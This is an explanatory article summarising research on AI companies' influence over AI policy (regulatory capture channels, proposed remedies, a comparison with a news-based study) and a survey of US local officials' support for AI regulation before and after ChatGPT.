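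Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement both inevitable and desirable, because companies know things about AI that regulators need to know. But companies' useful advice often also serves their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei about a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange was represented by former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the company.

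In debates about AI, "regulatory capture" usually means that large companies will support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep out new competitors, a theory that goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971. Wei and colleagues define it more broadly, to include cases where companies weaken rules, prevent them or escape enforcement at the public's expense.

The definition is hard to apply without agreement on what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. A law that gave up some transparency for faster innovation could look like capture to one expert and a sensible compromise to another.

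### The interviews

Wei conducted all 17 interviews online in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. The team found experts through their employers, published lists, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with different backgrounds and ideologies. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics or other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were with people at European or British organisations.

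The team didn't contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. This reduced the risk of self-serving answers but also left out the people who knew most about what the companies were trying to achieve. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the study.

In each interview, Wei showed the expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy, asked whether any were missing, then asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Wei and Ezell wrote a set of labels for the answers. Nick Gabrieli and Deshpande independently applied the labels to anonymised transcripts, and Wei and Ezell settled any disagreements. They report that agreement was very high but give no figure.

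Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. One described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One said that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, so they weren't trying to use regulation to protect their position, an argument specific to early 2024. The other thought that regulation would add little to the barriers facing new companies when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

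### How companies influence policy

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 | Arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy: making the industry's case directly | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, who then influence policy | 10 | Providing computing power that universities lack, which can steer research towards the companies' needs |
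| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status: benefiting from prestige or presumed expertise | 7 | Politicians adopting the views of a technology executive they want to be associated with |
| Media capture: influencing news coverage | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting events with news outlets |

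Companies can set the agenda in subtle ways. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have far more information than anyone else. Another interviewee said this can push out civil society groups by turning a political question into a technical one. Companies' voluntary safety policies may also become the starting point for legislation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, so setting the agenda isn't always harmful.

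The counts show in how many interviews experts identified a channel as important, not how much that channel affects policy. Wei gave every interviewee the same list, which probably reminded them of some channels they wouldn't have raised themselves. The experts could discuss only what they had seen or heard about, and a channel that works well in private may be hard to see. The sample was small and not random, and the counts for academic capture and information management differ by only one interview.

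Each channel's importance can also change quickly. In early 2024, four experts called donations and gifts important, and a fifth expected them to become important. By April 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were getting into political spending to influence AI rules, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

### Proposed remedies

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society so that both depend less on companies for information. This could include public computing resources for AI and full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Universities, think tanks and auditors would need money from outside the industry. Stricter ethics rules could limit which jobs officials take after leaving government. Civil society groups should have a say before anyone drafts a bill, because the first draft shapes much of what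 follows.

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Limits on moving between government and industry make it harder for government to hire technical experts, and wider consultation takes time while AI is developing quickly. Most interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence. Many thought targeted measures could do little about status and other cultural influences. Wei and colleagues describe their proposals as preliminary.

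### A comparison with news coverage

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, urging policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They compiled 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and news reports, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

Both studies suggest that companies put a lot of effort into shaping the debate. Influence on public discussion and knowledge was one of the two most common categories in the articles, and agenda-setting came first in the interviews. The most common argument in the articles, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100. The other leading category was companies ignoring existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, or interpreting them in contentious ways. This got less attention in the interviews, possibly because journalists find lawsuits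 easier to report on than private dinners.

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they count different things. Birhane and colleagues count hyping AI or sponsoring an event, whatever happens afterwards, while Wei's definition of capture requires a harmful policy outcome. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

Their results also depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Two people labelled each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they then agreed on final labels through discussion.

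### The survey of local officials

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in townships, municipalities and counties for the preprint *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which lists Hatz, Dreksler and Wei as equal contributors. The team argues that local officials matter because they influence state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington State.

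CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys public officials, drew random samples from its list of officials in places with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in April and May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after.

The paper's main text gives no response rates. Officials interested in AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. The respondents' districts were slightly larger, more Democratic and better educated than is typical, although 57% of the respondents were Republicans.

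| Officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The two surveys used separate samples, so they can show that support was higher among the officials who answered in 2023, but not that any particular official had changed their mind. Elections may have changed who held office, or publicity about AI may have changed who chose to respond.

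The increase is still hard to dismiss. A change in party balance can't explain it, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican than the 2022 one. It also remained statistically significant after Hatz and colleagues adjusted for party, age, education and several other characteristics.

Support rose by 25 percentage points among Republicans and by nine among Democrats, whose support had less room to grow. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant in the adjusted analysis, so the survey is better evidence that most Republican officials supported regulation by 2023 than that Republican support was growing faster than Democratic support.

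The survey also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the increase. Other prominent AI systems, including GPT-4, came out between the two waves, and public concern about AI was growing. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

### Support for particular policies

Across both years, 80% of the officials asked supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for people at risk of losing their jobs to automation, and 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Smaller majorities supported stronger antitrust rules (58%), stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%) and checks for bias in hiring systems (52%). Universal basic income was the only policy that a majority (58%) opposed.

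Republicans were less supportive of most of these policies, including the safety rules, hiring checks and retraining, but there was no statistically significant difference between the parties on data privacy. The parties disagreed more about policy than about the effects of AI, on which their expectations were fairly similar. Overall, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 62% expected more innovation.

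Support for particular policies and expectations about specific effects of AI did not change significantly between 2022 and 2023. Opinions may still have changed, since each official saw only five of the 15 policy questions, which made changes in those answers harder to detect. The preprint does report a shift on a broader question about AI's effects up to 2100. The share of officials who expected a positive overall effect fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected a negative one rose from 35% to 55%. That question was also part of a separate experiment, which makes the answers harder to interpret.

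### How prepared local governments are

Across the two survey waves, 57% of officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel well enough informed to make them. If they do have to decide, they may rely on companies for expertise, the kind of dependence that Wei's interviewees warned about at the national level.

Newer surveys suggest that interest in AI has grown faster than local governments' ability to manage it. In *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, Jordan (May 2026) cited figures showing that 96% of mayors were interested in using AI. Only 10% had assigned staff to it, and 9% of local governments had a formal policy on their own use of it.

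Small municipalities may have the least help with AI. In *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (2026), Silva, Schwanke and Ruff point out that most AI research and policy deals with federal, state or large city governments, while nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many of them from rural towns and villages. A third said their municipality already used AI tools, according to *New Research*, a summary by the state's association of counties (NYSAC).

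These newer figures are mainly about local governments' own use of AI, so they don't show whether the support for regulation that Hatz and colleagues found in 2023 has lasted.
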